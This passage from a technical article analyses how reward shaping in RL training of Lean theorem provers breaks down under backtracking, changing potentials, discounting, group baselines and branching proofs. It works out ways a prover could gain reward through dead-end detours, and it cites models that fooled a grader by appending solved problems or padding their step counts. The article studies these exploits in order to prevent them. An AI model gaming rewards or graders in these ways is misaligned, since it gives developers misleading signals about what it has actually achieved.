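\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(\Phi(v_i)-\Phi(u_i)\bigr)
= \Phi(v_m)-\Phi(u_1)+\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\bigl(\Phi(v_i)-\Phi(u_{i+1})\bigr).
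$$

The first two terms on the right are what a connected sequence would give. In the last sum, a term is zero whenever the next tactic starts where the previous one ended. The only terms left are those for jumps, so

$$
\text{surplus} = \sum_{\text{jumps}} \bigl(\Phi(\text{goal left})-\Phi(\text{goal resumed})\bigr).
$$

The surplus doesn't depend on the length of the abandoned branch. A prover that takes twenty tactics to reach x earns the same surplus as one that reaches it in a single tactic.

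The surplus can also be negative, which can teach a prover to give up. If x is a poor goal and the model assigns it a potential of 0.05, each detour adds 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15 to the total reward. Suppose the prover is at x and may either end the episode or return to the root for one last attempt, which succeeds with probability p. Ending at x gives a total of −0.2, since the final potential is zero. Going back gives −0.15 for reaching x and then p − 0.2 for the attempt, or p − 0.35 in all. So the prover goes back only if p is above 0.15, the size of the negative surplus, although the task reward alone would favour going back for any p above zero.

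Which sign is more likely depends on the search controller. If each goal's priority is used as its potential, the four jumps in the previous section's best-first run (A to R, B to A, A1 to B and B1 to A1) contribute −0.25, −0.25, −0.125 and −0.125. None is positive because a best-first controller leaves a goal only for one that ranks at least as high. If the controller ranks goals by potential, a positive surplus requires a goal like x, which ranks high until every tactic has failed there and the controller drops it. Monte Carlo tree search is more likely to produce a positive surplus because its exploration term sometimes makes it leave a goal that still has a high estimated value.

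### Charging for the jump

The direct fix is to compute each shaping reward from the state the prover actually left. The code can record the jump as its own step, as in the last column of the table, or fold it into the next tactic call. In the second version, `right` earns Φ(y) − Φ(x) = −0.1 after the detour instead of the usual +0.3, and the total is 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, trained visual agents, not provers, with a reward of this kind. An agent inspects images, stores evidence and answers a question. Its potential is the weighted share of subgoals for which it holds valid evidence, plus some credit for retrieving stored records. The reward at each step is the change in potential minus a fixed penalty for errors, so losing a verified subgoal and regaining it earns nothing overall. Agents trained this way completed 3.2 percentage points more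 tasks than agents trained with a cumulative reward, which gives credit for every verified subgoal again at each later step. The error penalty is not potential-based, so it alters the task, here deliberately.

The two ways of recording the jump give the same total reward but different training signals. If the next call's reward includes the jump, the same tactic on the same goal earns +0.3 or −0.1 depending on where the search has just been. That difference is noise to a tactic policy whose only input is the current goal. Recording the jump as a separate step avoids this noise, but then the later −0.4 has to count against the decision to run `left`. It does if the trainer evaluates each tactic by its return, the sum of the rewards that follow the decision. If the trainer uses only the tactic's own reward, `left` at +0.4 still beats `right` at +0.3.

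Some Lean training does score proofs tactic by tactic. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) trained models that write a whole proof at once. In a successful proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and those from the error onwards score −0.1. The trainer combines each tactic's score with the result of the whole proof, but does not add the scores of later tactics. When Kim and Yun did add later scores, using returns, the model proved 57.5% of the miniF2F test theorems with 64 samples each, compared with 59.2% for the simpler scheme. Their models never backtrack, so there are no jumps to penalize. If a trainer of this kind allowed backtracking, penalizing the jump would not be enough, because the penalty would not be included in the score of the tactic that caused it.

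Kim and Yun also offer a potential-based interpretation of their scores, but say that it doesn't guarantee optimality. For any single finished run, one can set the final potential to 0 and work backwards, choosing each earlier potential so that the differences match the rewards, even the faulty rewards above. The direct proof has shaping rewards that sum to −0.2, so its root gets potential 0.2. The run with one detour and an unrewarded jump has shaping rewards that sum to +0.2, so its root gets potential −0.2. Policy invariance requires a starting potential that the agent cannot influence, but here the starting potential depends on how many detours the agent makes. The potential therefore has to be fixed before the run, or at least at the moment of each visit.

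### When rewards are discounted

At γ = 1, the direct proof and the detour earn the same total repaired reward, because they also earn the same total task reward. Discounting lowers the detour's return, but the implementer must then decide whether a jump takes up a time step. If it doesn't, the shaping reward for jumping from u to v is Φ(v) − Φ(u). If it does, the shaping reward is γΦ(v) − Φ(u).

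With γ = 0.9, the direct proof has a shaped return of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. One detour lowers this to 0.81 − 0.2 = 0.61 if the jump takes no time and to 0.729 − 0.2 = 0.529 if it takes one step. In each case the shaped return is the discounted task reward minus the root's potential, as it should be. Mixing up the two rules leaves an error of (1 − γ)Φ(v), discounted to the time of the jump. In this example the error is 0.018 per detour, which is small but always has the same sign.

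Jumps that earn no shaping reward are still unsafe under discounting. A best policy now exists, but it never proves anything. Each visit to x earns 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.34. If jumps take no time, repeating the visit forever is worth 0.34 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.4, compared with 0.7 for proving the theorem at once. If each jump takes a step, the endless loop is still worth about 1.8. The dead end doesn't need a higher potential than y. If jumps take no time, any potential above 0.3 is enough.

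Backtracking without a shaping reward can also favour returning to low-potential goals. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that, with γ below 1 and positive potentials, a step that raises the potential only slightly has a negative shaping reward. For the reward to be positive, the increase must exceed Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.9, this threshold is about 0.02 at the root and about 0.06 at y, so moving from y to a goal rated 0.55 gives a reward of 0.495 − 0.5 = −0.005. On a connected path, these small losses are part of the telescoping sum and do no harm. When jumps have no shaping reward, a prover can avoid the losses by going back to a goal with a low potential, where almost any increase gives a positive reward.

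### Potentials that change between visits

So far each goal has kept the same potential. In practice the potential often comes from a neural network that is still being trained, and a prover may return to a goal after the network has changed.

Suppose the code correctly applies the shaping reward to jumps, but stores the root's potential of 0.2 in the search tree and never updates it. While the prover works on x, the network raises its estimate for the root to 0.3. The jump back uses the new estimate and earns 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, but the next tactic from the root subtracts the stored 0.2 instead of 0.3. Each further round trip earns (0.6 − 0.2) + (0.3 − 0.6) = 0.1, so the prover can again gain reward from detours. If the estimate had fallen to 0.1, each round trip would lose 0.1.

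The estimate for x can cause a larger error. A prover usually learns that x is a dead end by working there. Suppose it earned credit for a potential of 0.6 on arrival, and by the time it leaves, the network rates x at 0.1. If the code uses the new estimate, the jump earns 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1 instead of −0.4. The more accurate estimate therefore makes the reward worse, because the detour now earns a net 0.5, more than it did when the jump earned nothing.

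The rule that prevents both errors comes from Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. They let the potential depend on time and define the shaping reward as

$$F(s,t,s',t')=\gamma\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t),$$

where t is the time when the agent arrived at s and t′ the time when it arrived at s′. Whatever number the agent received on arrival is the number it gives back on departure. The sum then telescopes as before, and the return falls by the potential of the first state at the time of the first visit. In the example, the jump from x must subtract 0.6, even if everybody now knows that 0.6 was wrong. Alternatively, the code can treat the drop from 0.6 to 0.1 as a step of its own, with a shaping reward of −0.5, and subtract 0.1 on departure. That suits a prover whose state includes the list of failed tactics, since each failure then changes the state.

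Devlin and Kudenko tested the rule on an agent learning to find its way through a maze where the shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a cell, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the potential was a random number between 0 and the agent's distance from the goal, which tends to reward moving away. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the agents learned the 41-step route in both versions, although more slowly than without shaping. So an agent can learn the shortest route while the potential is still changing.

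The rule is harder to follow when a learner uses *replay*, meaning that it stores old transitions and trains on them many times. For example, the stored step from the root to x originally earned 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, but with later estimates of 0.3 for the root and 0.1 for x, it would earn −0.2. The rewards are consistent if the system keeps all the original values or recomputes them all, but not if it mixes old and new estimates. Bahrpeyma explains that both consistent options have drawbacks. If the system keeps the original rewards, a training batch combines rewards from many versions of the potential, so the targets for the value estimates keep changing. If it recomputes everything with the newest version, each recomputation is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, but the learner faces a new problem every time the potential changes. Bahrpeyma's review found no controlled study of which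 option is better. A prover's stored data must also include the jumps, or the rewards won't balance under either option.

Even with correct pairing, a potential that scores actions as well as states can also change which policy is best. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found this flaw in a published method that learned such a potential from advice during training. The method's inventors had argued that starting the potential at zero would leave the best policy unchanged. But the amount left after telescoping is the potential at the time of the decision. Once learning has begun, that potential is no longer zero, and it differs between actions. A prover would have the same problem if its potential rated pairs of goals and tactics, for example by using the tactic policy's probabilities. Behboudian and colleagues derived a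 correction, but with it, good advice no longer sped up learning.

### Attempts that start from different goals

Some provers restart from a stored goal instead of continuing the search. If the training code treats each restart as a separate episode, no episode contains a jump, and the shaping rewards in each one telescope correctly. Comparing returns across episodes is still a problem, because shaping lowers each return by the potential of that episode's starting goal.

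Many recent trainers rely on such comparisons. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several attempts, and the trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each one and divides by the standard deviation. Attempts above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a group contains one success and one failure from the root, and one of each from y:

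| Attempt | Task reward | Shaped return | Distance from the group average, unshaped | Distance from the group average, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root, success | 1 | 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.65 |
| Root, failure | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| y, success | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.35 |
| y, failure | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.65 |

The success from the root gets almost twice the credit of the success from y. In another group, three attempts succeed from the root and one succeeds from a nearly finished goal with potential 0.9. The shaped returns are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. Without shaping, all four returns would be equal and the group would have no effect. The last attempt's shaped return is about 1.7 standard deviations below the group's average, so the update makes a correct proof less likely.

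How much this matters depends on what chooses the starting goals. If a fixed procedure chooses them, the shift is the same for every attempt from a given goal, so in a plain policy-gradient method it averages out over many samples and only adds noise. Dividing by the standard deviation and limiting the size of updates, as GRPO does, make the cancellation inexact. If a learned search controller chooses the starting goals, the shift biases its choices. Suppose one goal has a potential of 0.5 and a true success rate of 60%, and another has a potential of 0.05 and a true success rate of 20%. Their shaped returns average 0.1 and 0.15, so the controller learns to restart from the second goal, which is a third as likely to lead to a proof.

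Both problems disappear if the trainer adds the starting potential back to each return, or if it treats the whole search as one episode and counts the jumps. For the tactic policy alone, comparing only attempts from the same goal is also enough. Kim and Yun do this by default, since all four attempts in a group begin at the theorem statement. Chen and colleagues more loosely compare actions from the same task and stage whose starting progress rounds to the same tenth, so starting progress can differ by up to 0.1 within a group.

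Backtracking also makes attempts differ in length, and group averages can mishandle that too. *Stop Summation* (2025), a study of step rewards for mathematics written in ordinary language, describes a baseline that subtracted an average reward at every step. Of two solutions with the same total reward, the longer one therefore lost more, and the model eventually wrote its whole solution as a single step. The paper avoided this by computing the baseline per token. In a prover, a per-step baseline would penalize every detour, regardless of the shaping reward it received.

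### Running out of time at a promising goal

The final potential has to be zero at a time-out, which is easy to forget in a tree search. Time usually runs out between two tactic calls, so the log has no entry where the code could record the last deduction from the reward.

If the last goal keeps its potential, a prover that moves to x and waits there until time runs out earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, although no proof is possible from x. The code therefore has to add a closing step that subtracts the last goal's potential.

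Time-outs can also create a bad incentive when the reward uses no potential. Kim and Yun allowed Lean 15 seconds to check each proof, and they describe treating anything longer as a failure with tactic scores of zero. An ordinary failed proof has tactic scores of −0.05 and −0.1, so a failing model would do slightly better by writing something too slow to check. There is little sign that this mattered in practice, since the trained model proved 59.2% of theorems, compared with 57.9% for one trained on outcomes alone.

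### What the kernel check prevents

None of these errors can make an invalid proof count as valid, because the reward of 1 still depends on the kernel. This rules out some of the worst behaviour seen elsewhere. *ScalePRM* (2025), which used a generative model to grade informal mathematics, reports that models learned to append an unrelated problem they had already solved. The grader gave full marks for the wrong problem, and test accuracy fell almost to zero. This trick would not earn the reward of 1 in a proof assistant, because the kernel checks the proof against the stated theorem.

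The kernel does not control rewards for unfinished work, however. In the example with γ = 1 and no reward for jumps, if the final potential is zero and the prover has ten tactic calls, the best plan is to visit x eight times and then prove the theorem, for a total of 4.0. This wastes time but still produces a valid proof. Now suppose `exact h` stands for a difficult last step that works with probability p. After eight detours, using the last two calls on the proof adds p − 0.2 on average. Visiting x twice more adds 0.4 and then −0.2, or 0.2 in all. If p is below 40%, the prover does better by never attempting the proof. Making all potentials ten times smaller lowers this threshold to 4%, but only giving the jumps the correct reward removes it.

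Models have learned comparable habits in informal mathematics. *ScalePRM* describes models that split simple operations into many tiny steps, which raises their share of correct steps. In *Stop Summation*, one run combined step rewards with a verifiable reward for the final answer, but with the step rewards doubled, it still collapsed at training step 365.

No documented case of a Lean or Isabelle prover learning to collect shaping rewards by backtracking has been found. The closest reports from Lean concern milder problems. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tried a reward based on how each tactic changes the number of open goals, which did slightly worse than a plain reward for success and failure. Kim and Yun show a failed attempt at a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. Their model wrote out nine special cases of a hypothesis, simplified them and then called an automatic tactic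 that could not handle the goal. Lean accepted every line before that call, so those lines received the milder score although they had brought the proof no closer.

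## Does backtracking matter if the search only plans and the proof is the episode?

The surplus from unpaid jumps appears only if the training code adds up rewards in the order in which the search ran. Many provers never do this, which may be one reason why no documented case has turned up. They search until they find a proof, then train on the proof and discard the rest of the search tree. So the effect of backtracking depends on what the training system treats as the episode:

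| What counts as the episode | Does it contain jumps? | What a shaping reward could change |
|---|---|---|
| The whole search | Yes | The reward for every tactic and jump |
| The finished proof, with search as the planner | No | The order in which the search explores |
| A successful proof, kept as an example to imitate | No | Which proofs the search finds and the system keeps |
| One proof written from start to finish, with no search | No | The credit for each tactic |

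TacticZero, a prover for the proof assistant HOL4, belongs in the first row. Some systems fit two rows because they plan with a search and then imitate what the search found.

### How AlphaProof and NanoProof train

AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's Lean prover, which proved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes its training loop. A program called the matchmaker picks one of about 80 million formal statements, sets a search budget and assigns the task of either proving or disproving the statement. A 3-billion-parameter network takes the current proof state as input, proposes tactics and estimates the return from that state.

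The search then runs in rounds, called simulations. Each simulation starts at the root and follows one tactic after another until it reaches a state the search has not yet expanded. There the network proposes new tactics, Lean runs them, and the search discards the invalid ones. The search then uses the network's estimate for that state to update the average value of each tactic on the path. The search stops when it finds a proof or disproof, or when its budget runs out.

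The system filters out failed attempts and trains the network only on finished proofs, which it extracts from the search tree. For each state in a proof, it trains the network to predict the tactic used there and trains the network's value estimate on the return from that state.

Each tactic has a reward of −1, to encourage short proofs. Hubert and colleagues define the value of a state by the number of tactics in the proof itself, or in its longest branch if the proof splits. The return for `weaken` is therefore −3, even though the search ran four tactics. The dead end after `left` does not lower the return or appear in the training data.

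AlphaProof builds on the game-playing system AlphaZero but searches differently. In chess, AlphaZero searches, plays a move and searches again from the new position. AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and never commits to a tactic, so it can return to any part of the tree. This is possible because there is no opponent and Lean can restore every earlier state exactly.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open system whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. It uses a network of 1 billion parameters and less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. The agent receives its reward only when every goal has a valid tactic, and the reward is minus the depth of the finished proof tree. After training, the system proved 50.8% of the miniF2F test theorems within 16 attempts each. Like AlphaProof, it runs a single search per theorem, commits to no tactic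 during the search, and learns from the successful proofs.

Neither system uses a shaping reward. It is still possible to calculate what would happen if a developer added one.

### Each simulation is a connected path

A single simulation of this kind begins at the root and applies each tactic to the state that the previous tactic produced, so it contains no jumps, even though the search tree can contain hundreds. The next simulation begins at the root again, and no reward passes between the two.

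Suppose a simulation visits $s_0, \ldots, s_L$ with task rewards $r_t$, and let $v(s_L)$ be the network's estimate of the return from the last state. Without shaping, the search passes back $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^L v(s_L)$. With shaping, and some estimate v′ at the end, it passes back

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t\bigl(r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)+\gamma^L v'(s_L)\\
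&\qquad=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^L\bigl(\Phi(s_L)+v'(s_L)\bigr)-\Phi(s_0).
\end{aligned}
$$

If v′ = v − Φ, the potential of the last state cancels, leaving the unshaped value minus Φ(s₀). The same calculation from any state s along the path shifts the value of every tactic available there by −Φ(s), so their ranking by value stays the same.

A network that learns from shaped returns learns v − Φ by itself, since the shaped return from each state is lower by that state's potential. The danger is adding shaping rewards to a search that still uses a network trained without them. The dead end x and the useful goal y from the previous section show the effect. With γ = 1, their potentials are 0.6 and 0.5, and the root's is 0.2. Suppose the network's estimates of success are 0.35 for x and 0.40 for y:

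| Value passed back to the root | `left`, to x | `right`, to y |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Shaping, with the old estimates | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Shaping, with estimates lowered by Φ | 0.15 | 0.20 |

In the middle row, the search ranks the dead end higher. Once every option at x has failed, the search must also lower the value of x from the usual 0 for a failed goal to −0.6. Otherwise, `left` would keep its 0.4 for reaching x.

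This mistake wastes part of the search budget, but it is less harmful than omitting the shaping term from a backtracking jump, because detours can't earn unlimited reward. The search averages over simulations instead of adding them up, so ten visits to x still give `left` a value of 0.4, not 4. When a simulation reaches a finished proof, the potential there is zero, so the error disappears from that path.

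Even a correct shift can change the search order if the search transforms the values afterwards. AlphaProof converts a value V into a score $Q = \gamma^{-V-1}$ and adds a bonus for rarely tried tactics. Since V is minus the number of tactics left, a tactic that finishes the proof has a score of 1, and longer proofs have lower scores. If shaping lowers V by Φ(s), the new score is $\gamma^{\Phi(s)}Q$. The ranking by Q alone is unchanged, but the exploration bonus now has a different weight relative to the score.

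For example, suppose γ is 0.98, as in NanoProof's search, and a goal has potential −30 because it seems to be 30 tactics from the end. One tactic leads to a proof of 30 tactics, counting itself, and another to a proof of 32. Without shaping, their scores are 0.557 and 0.535, so an exploration bonus of 0.03 for the second puts it ahead. With shaping, the scores are 1.020 and 0.980, and the same bonus is too small. Adding Φ(s) back to V before the conversion restores the unshaped scores.

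A search that compares different states must include the shaping reward for moving between them. In the earlier VERITAS example, expanding the root scored 1.18 and moving to its child scored 1.23. If the root has potential 0.2 and the child 0.5, subtracting each state's potential from its score gives 0.98 and 0.73, which reverses the choice. Adding the shaping reward for reaching the child, 0.3, raises the move's score to 1.03 and restores the original gap of 0.05.

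In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), Lample, Lachaux and colleagues use simulations that descend into all the subgoals of a tactic at once, so one simulation can follow several paths and end at several goals. Each branch is still connected, but whether the branches' potentials cancel depends on how the search combines the subgoals' values.

### Best-first search with shaping is A\* search

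A best-first controller jumps between branches, but it can still use shaping rewards safely if it sums them along each path in the tree. Each new state's total is its parent's total plus the reward for the tactic that leads to it, so the order in which the controller visited other branches doesn't affect the sum.

Let γ = 1 and let the controller always expand the state with the highest total. By telescoping, the total for a state s is

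$$
\text{task reward on the path to } s + \Phi(s) - \Phi(\text{root}).
$$

The last term is the same for every state in the tree, so the controller ranks states by path reward plus potential. If each tactic has a reward of −1 and Φ(s) is minus the estimated number of tactics left, the state with the smallest sum of tactics used and estimated tactics left ranks highest. This is the rule used by A\*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, with the shaping reward serving as the distance estimate.

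Suppose a theorem has two proofs. One goes through A, A1, A2 and A3 and takes five tactics, and the other goes through B and B1 and takes three. The estimated number of tactics left is 3 at the root, so Φ(root) = −3:

| State | Tactics used | Estimated tactics left | Total without shaping | Total with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| A1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
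| B1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Proof through B | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Proof through A | 5 | 0 | −5 | −2 |

Without shaping, the controller expands both branches level by level and finds the short proof on its fourth or fifth expansion, depending on how it breaks ties. With shaping, it expands the root, B and B1, and finds the short proof on the third expansion. The short proof is better by two tactics in both columns, because shaping adds 3 to every finished proof's total.

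Johnson's algorithm for shortest paths relies on the same cancellation. It gives each point in a network a number and adjusts the length of each link by the difference between the numbers at its two ends. The adjusted links have no negative lengths, which makes the search easier. Every route between the same two points changes by the same amount, so the shortest route remains the shortest.

However, the first proof found may not be the best one. Suppose the estimate for B is much too high, at seven tactics instead of two, so B's total with shaping falls to −5. The states along the other branch all have totals of −2, so the controller follows that branch to the end and finds the five-tactic proof first. A\* avoids this when its estimates never exceed the true number of tactics left, because the first finished proof to reach the front of the queue is then a shortest one. Estimates from a learned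 potential aren't guaranteed to meet that condition.

The argument also requires the controller to rank states by the whole total. If it uses only the latest shaping reward, it favors large improvements from poor starting points. For example, it prefers a step from potential 0.2 to 0.6 over a step from 0.7 to 0.8, although the second leads to a more promising goal.

### What the model imitates

AlphaProof trains its tactic policy to make the tactics in its example proofs more likely, not to maximize a reward directly. The trainer draws 10% of its examples from human-written proofs and 90% from proofs and disproofs that the search found. A shaping reward would not enter this training objective, so it could affect the tactic policy only by changing which proofs the search finds.

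That effect can occur even when the shaping reward is correct. In the example above, a poor estimate for B makes the search return the five-tactic proof, and if the search stops there, the model learns to start with A. Policy invariance guarantees that shaping doesn't change which proof has the highest return, but this training method imitates the proof the search found, whether or not a better one exists. With a limited search budget, the potential can also determine whether the search finds any proof of a hard theorem.

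Lample and colleagues report that how they select proofs for training has a large effect on performance. They train the tactic policy only on a minimal proof of each solved theorem. They minimize the number of steps in Metamath, another formal language, and the tactics' processor time in Lean.

A finished proof can also contain steps that contribute nothing, even though it contains no abandoned branches. Kripner and Straka give an example in which the search proved an identity for complex numbers with 30 tactics, many of which only rearranged terms. Their system removes a tactic whenever the proof still works without it. This reduced the proof to `rw`, `ring_nf` and `norm_num`, and the model learns only from those three steps. In a representative run, the system shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

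NanoProof also rejects any tactic that leads back to a goal already on the path from the root, which saves search time and keeps loops out of the training data. In one run, this check rejected 18% of otherwise valid tactics.

A faulty reward can still do harm if the system uses it to decide which searches to learn from. Suppose a developer keeps only the top half of successful searches by total reward, and the totals omit the change in potential when the search backtracks. In the earlier example, a search with n detours has a total of 0.8 + 0.4n, so this filter favours searches with more detours. The proofs it keeps do not contain the detours, but they come disproportionately from theorems with many promising dead ends. Ranking by the return of the finished proof avoids this, provided the developer compares proofs of the same theorem or adds the starting potential back.

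Dead ends can also enter training through the value estimate. Lample and colleagues train theirs on the search tree as well as on finished proofs. The target is 1 for a solved goal, 0 for a goal where every tactic failed, and the search's own estimate for any other goal it has visited often enough. The training data therefore includes goals like x, which AlphaProof's filter removes. A developer who adds shaping must subtract each goal's potential from its target, including for goals that failed.

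### When the model writes one proof without searching

Kim and Yun's models write a whole proof at once. In their decision process, the state is the text written so far, and each tactic adds to it. Nothing removes text, so the process cannot jump or return to an earlier state.

In a failed proof, every tactic from the first error onwards scores −0.1 instead of −0.05, even if Lean accepts some later ones. The trainer subtracts the success rate of the theorem's four attempts from each tactic score. It then adds the result to the usual credit for the whole proof, but only at the first token of each tactic, which usually names the tactic.

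They trained on 10,000 theorems, starting from STP-Lean, an existing prover with 7 billion parameters. The following results show the share of test theorems proved, with standard deviations. ProofNet is a benchmark of university-level mathematics:

| Training | miniF2F, 32 samples | miniF2F, 64 samples | ProofNet, 32 samples | ProofNet, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean before this training | 55.9 ± 0.2% | 56.7 ± 0.2% | 17.2 ± 0% | 19.1 ± 0.4% |
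| Whole-proof reward only | 55.7 ± 1.0% | 57.9 ± 0.5% | 17.4 ± 0.6% | 19.0 ± 0.3% |
| Whole-proof reward and tactic scores | 57.1 ± 0.8% | 59.2 ± 0.5% | 18.6 ± 0.3% | 19.0 ± 0.3% |
| Whole-proof reward and returns from tactic scores | 55.3 ± 0.4% | 57.5 ± 0.2% | 18.1 ± 0.3% | 18.6 ± 0.3% |

The tactic scores appear to give a small benefit over the whole-proof reward alone. They raise the miniF2F results by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points, each about three of the test set's 244 theorems. At 32 samples, the difference is within the combined spread of the two results. It is clearer at 64 samples, but at that sample count there is no gain on ProofNet. With a second model, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the miniF2F gains were 1.0 and 0.4 points.

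It is less clear that the benefit comes from knowing where the proof failed. Kim and Yun also tried giving every tactic in a failed proof the same score of −0.1. These scores don't show where the error is, yet the model proved 57.7% of miniF2F theorems with 32 samples and 58.7% with 64, about as many as with the full method. On ProofNet, the uniform scores did worse, at 17.6% and 18.1%. Much of the gain on miniF2F may therefore come from repeating the result of the whole proof at the first token of each tactic.

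The weaker results in the last row of the table are not evidence against potential-based shaping either. Each tactic in a successful proof scores 1, so the first tactic of a three-tactic proof has a return of 3 from the tactic scores. Adding a useless fourth tactic raises that return to 4, which would not happen with a potential-based reward.

A potential-based version would lower the total reward for every attempt at a theorem by the same amount, the potential of the empty proof. If the trainer gave the whole proof a single score, subtracting the group average would therefore cancel the shaping. Shaping can affect training only when the trainer credits each tactic separately.

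With γ = 1, a tactic's return is then the task reward minus the potential of the text before it. If the potentials before the three tactics of `weaken` are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the tactics in a successful proof have returns of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If the last tactic fails instead, the returns are −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8, so the penalty is largest where the proof had looked most promising. Kim and Yun's scores for failed proofs follow a coarser version of this pattern, with a larger penalty from the first error onwards.

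### Why a failed proof cannot recover

Kim and Yun's own potential-based interpretation starts from the probability that an unfinished proof will become a valid one. They assume that after the first error the proof "can no longer be repaired", so the probability falls to zero and stays there. In reinforcement learning, a state that the agent can never leave is an *absorbing state*. The assumption is reasonable for their models because a line that Lean rejects stays in the text and invalidates the whole proof.

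The interpretation also assumes that the probability of success never falls before the first error. It multiplies the chances of avoiding an error at each remaining step, so every accepted tactic removes one factor and leaves the product the same or higher. `weaken` is a counterexample. Suppose the model chooses `left` or `right` with equal probability and always finishes the proof if it can. The probability of success is 0.5 before the choice and falls to 0 after `left`, even though Lean accepts that tactic. The formula works only if the risk of a later error doesn't depend on which accepted tactic the model chose.

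Kim and Yun claim no formal guarantee, and the scores cannot come from one fixed potential. The empty proof would need a potential of −3 to reproduce the scores for a successful three-tactic proof, but +0.2 to reproduce them for a failed proof with two accepted tactics and one error.

Backtracking contradicts the assumption of permanent failure. After `exact h` fails on the goal q, a prover that can return to q ∨ p still has a good chance of success, so the potential has to rise again when the prover backtracks. Using the same scoring rule on a search log would also give steps the wrong scores. If the search succeeds, every tactic in the log scores 1, including `left` and the failed `exact h`. If the search runs out of time, every tactic after the first error scores −0.1, even if the prover had backtracked and was one step from a proof.

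## What happens to shaping when one tactic leaves several goals?

Even without backtracking, a proof can branch into several goals. Lample and colleagues illustrate this with a Lean proof that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k. The tactic `induction k` leaves two goals. The base case, n + 0 ≤ m + 0, follows from the hypothesis by `exact`. The induction step is to prove n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1, given n + k ≤ m + k. A rewrite removes the +1 from both sides, and a second `exact` closes the goal. The shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is defined for a single next state s′, but `induction k` produces two.

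Because one tactic can leave several goals, Kripner and Straka note that their setting "deviates from a simple Markov Decision Process". *Branching Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops a separate theory for episodes that form trees, with its own value functions and Bellman equations. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) recounts that researchers in integer programming also had to redefine their Bellman updates when one step produced two states. The 1999 shaping theorem concerns ordinary MDPs, so determining whether shaping is harmless on a proof tree requires a separate calculation.

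### One tactic, then every goal it leaves

When a tactic can leave several goals, proof search is usually represented as an *AND-OR tree*. A goal is an OR node because one successful tactic is enough to prove it. The set of goals that a tactic leaves is an AND node because the prover has to prove all of them. A goal is solved if some tactic closes it outright or leaves only solved goals. A finished proof therefore contains one tactic for each of its goals, and every goal that those tactics leave.

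The value of a goal depends on how the values of the goals below it combine. Three rules are common, and they give different values for the induction proof:

| Rule | What the value of a goal measures | Value of the induction proof |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Minus the number of tactics in the proof | −4 |
| Minimum | Minus the number of tactics on the longest branch | −3 |
| Product | The chance of proving every remaining goal | 0.45, if the two goals have chances of 0.9 and 0.5 |

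### Counting every tactic

Under the sum rule, the natural shaping reward for a tactic that turns goal g into the goals C(g) is

$$F(g) = \gamma\sum_{c\in C(g)}\Phi(c)-\Phi(g).$$

Let d(g) be the number of tactics between the root and g, and discount each reward by depth. Over a finished proof tree, the total is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_g \gamma^{d(g)}F(g)
&=\sum_g\sum_{c\in C(g)}\gamma^{d(g)+1}\Phi(c)-\sum_g\gamma^{d(g)}\Phi(g)\\
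&=\sum_{g\neq\text{root}}\gamma^{d(g)}\Phi(g)-\sum_g\gamma^{d(g)}\Phi(g)\\
&=-\Phi(\text{root}).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line holds because exactly one tactic, one level up, produces each goal other than the root. So the potentials telescope over a tree just as they do along a path. A tactic that closes a goal g leaves no new goals, so its sum is empty, its shaping reward is −Φ(g), and the closed goal needs no potential of its own.

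The induction proof shows the cancellation with γ = 1 and deliberately inaccurate potentials:

| Tactic | Potential of its goal | Potentials of the goals it leaves | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `induction k` | −5 | −1 and −3 | +1 |
| `exact`, base case | −1 | none | +1 |
| Rewrite | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| `exact`, induction step | −1 | none | +1 |

The shaping rewards add up to 5, which is −Φ(root), and every other finished proof of this theorem would also gain 5.

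If time runs out before the proof is finished, the potentials of all open goals remain in the total, each multiplied by $\gamma^{d}$ for its depth. Suppose γ = 1, the potentials are positive, and one tactic splits a theorem with potential 0.5 into eight goals with potential 0.5 each. A prover that stops there has a total of 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, more than the reward of 1 for a proof. Training code written for a single path might subtract only the potential of the last goal the prover worked on, which leaves 3.0, but it has to subtract the potential of every open goal.

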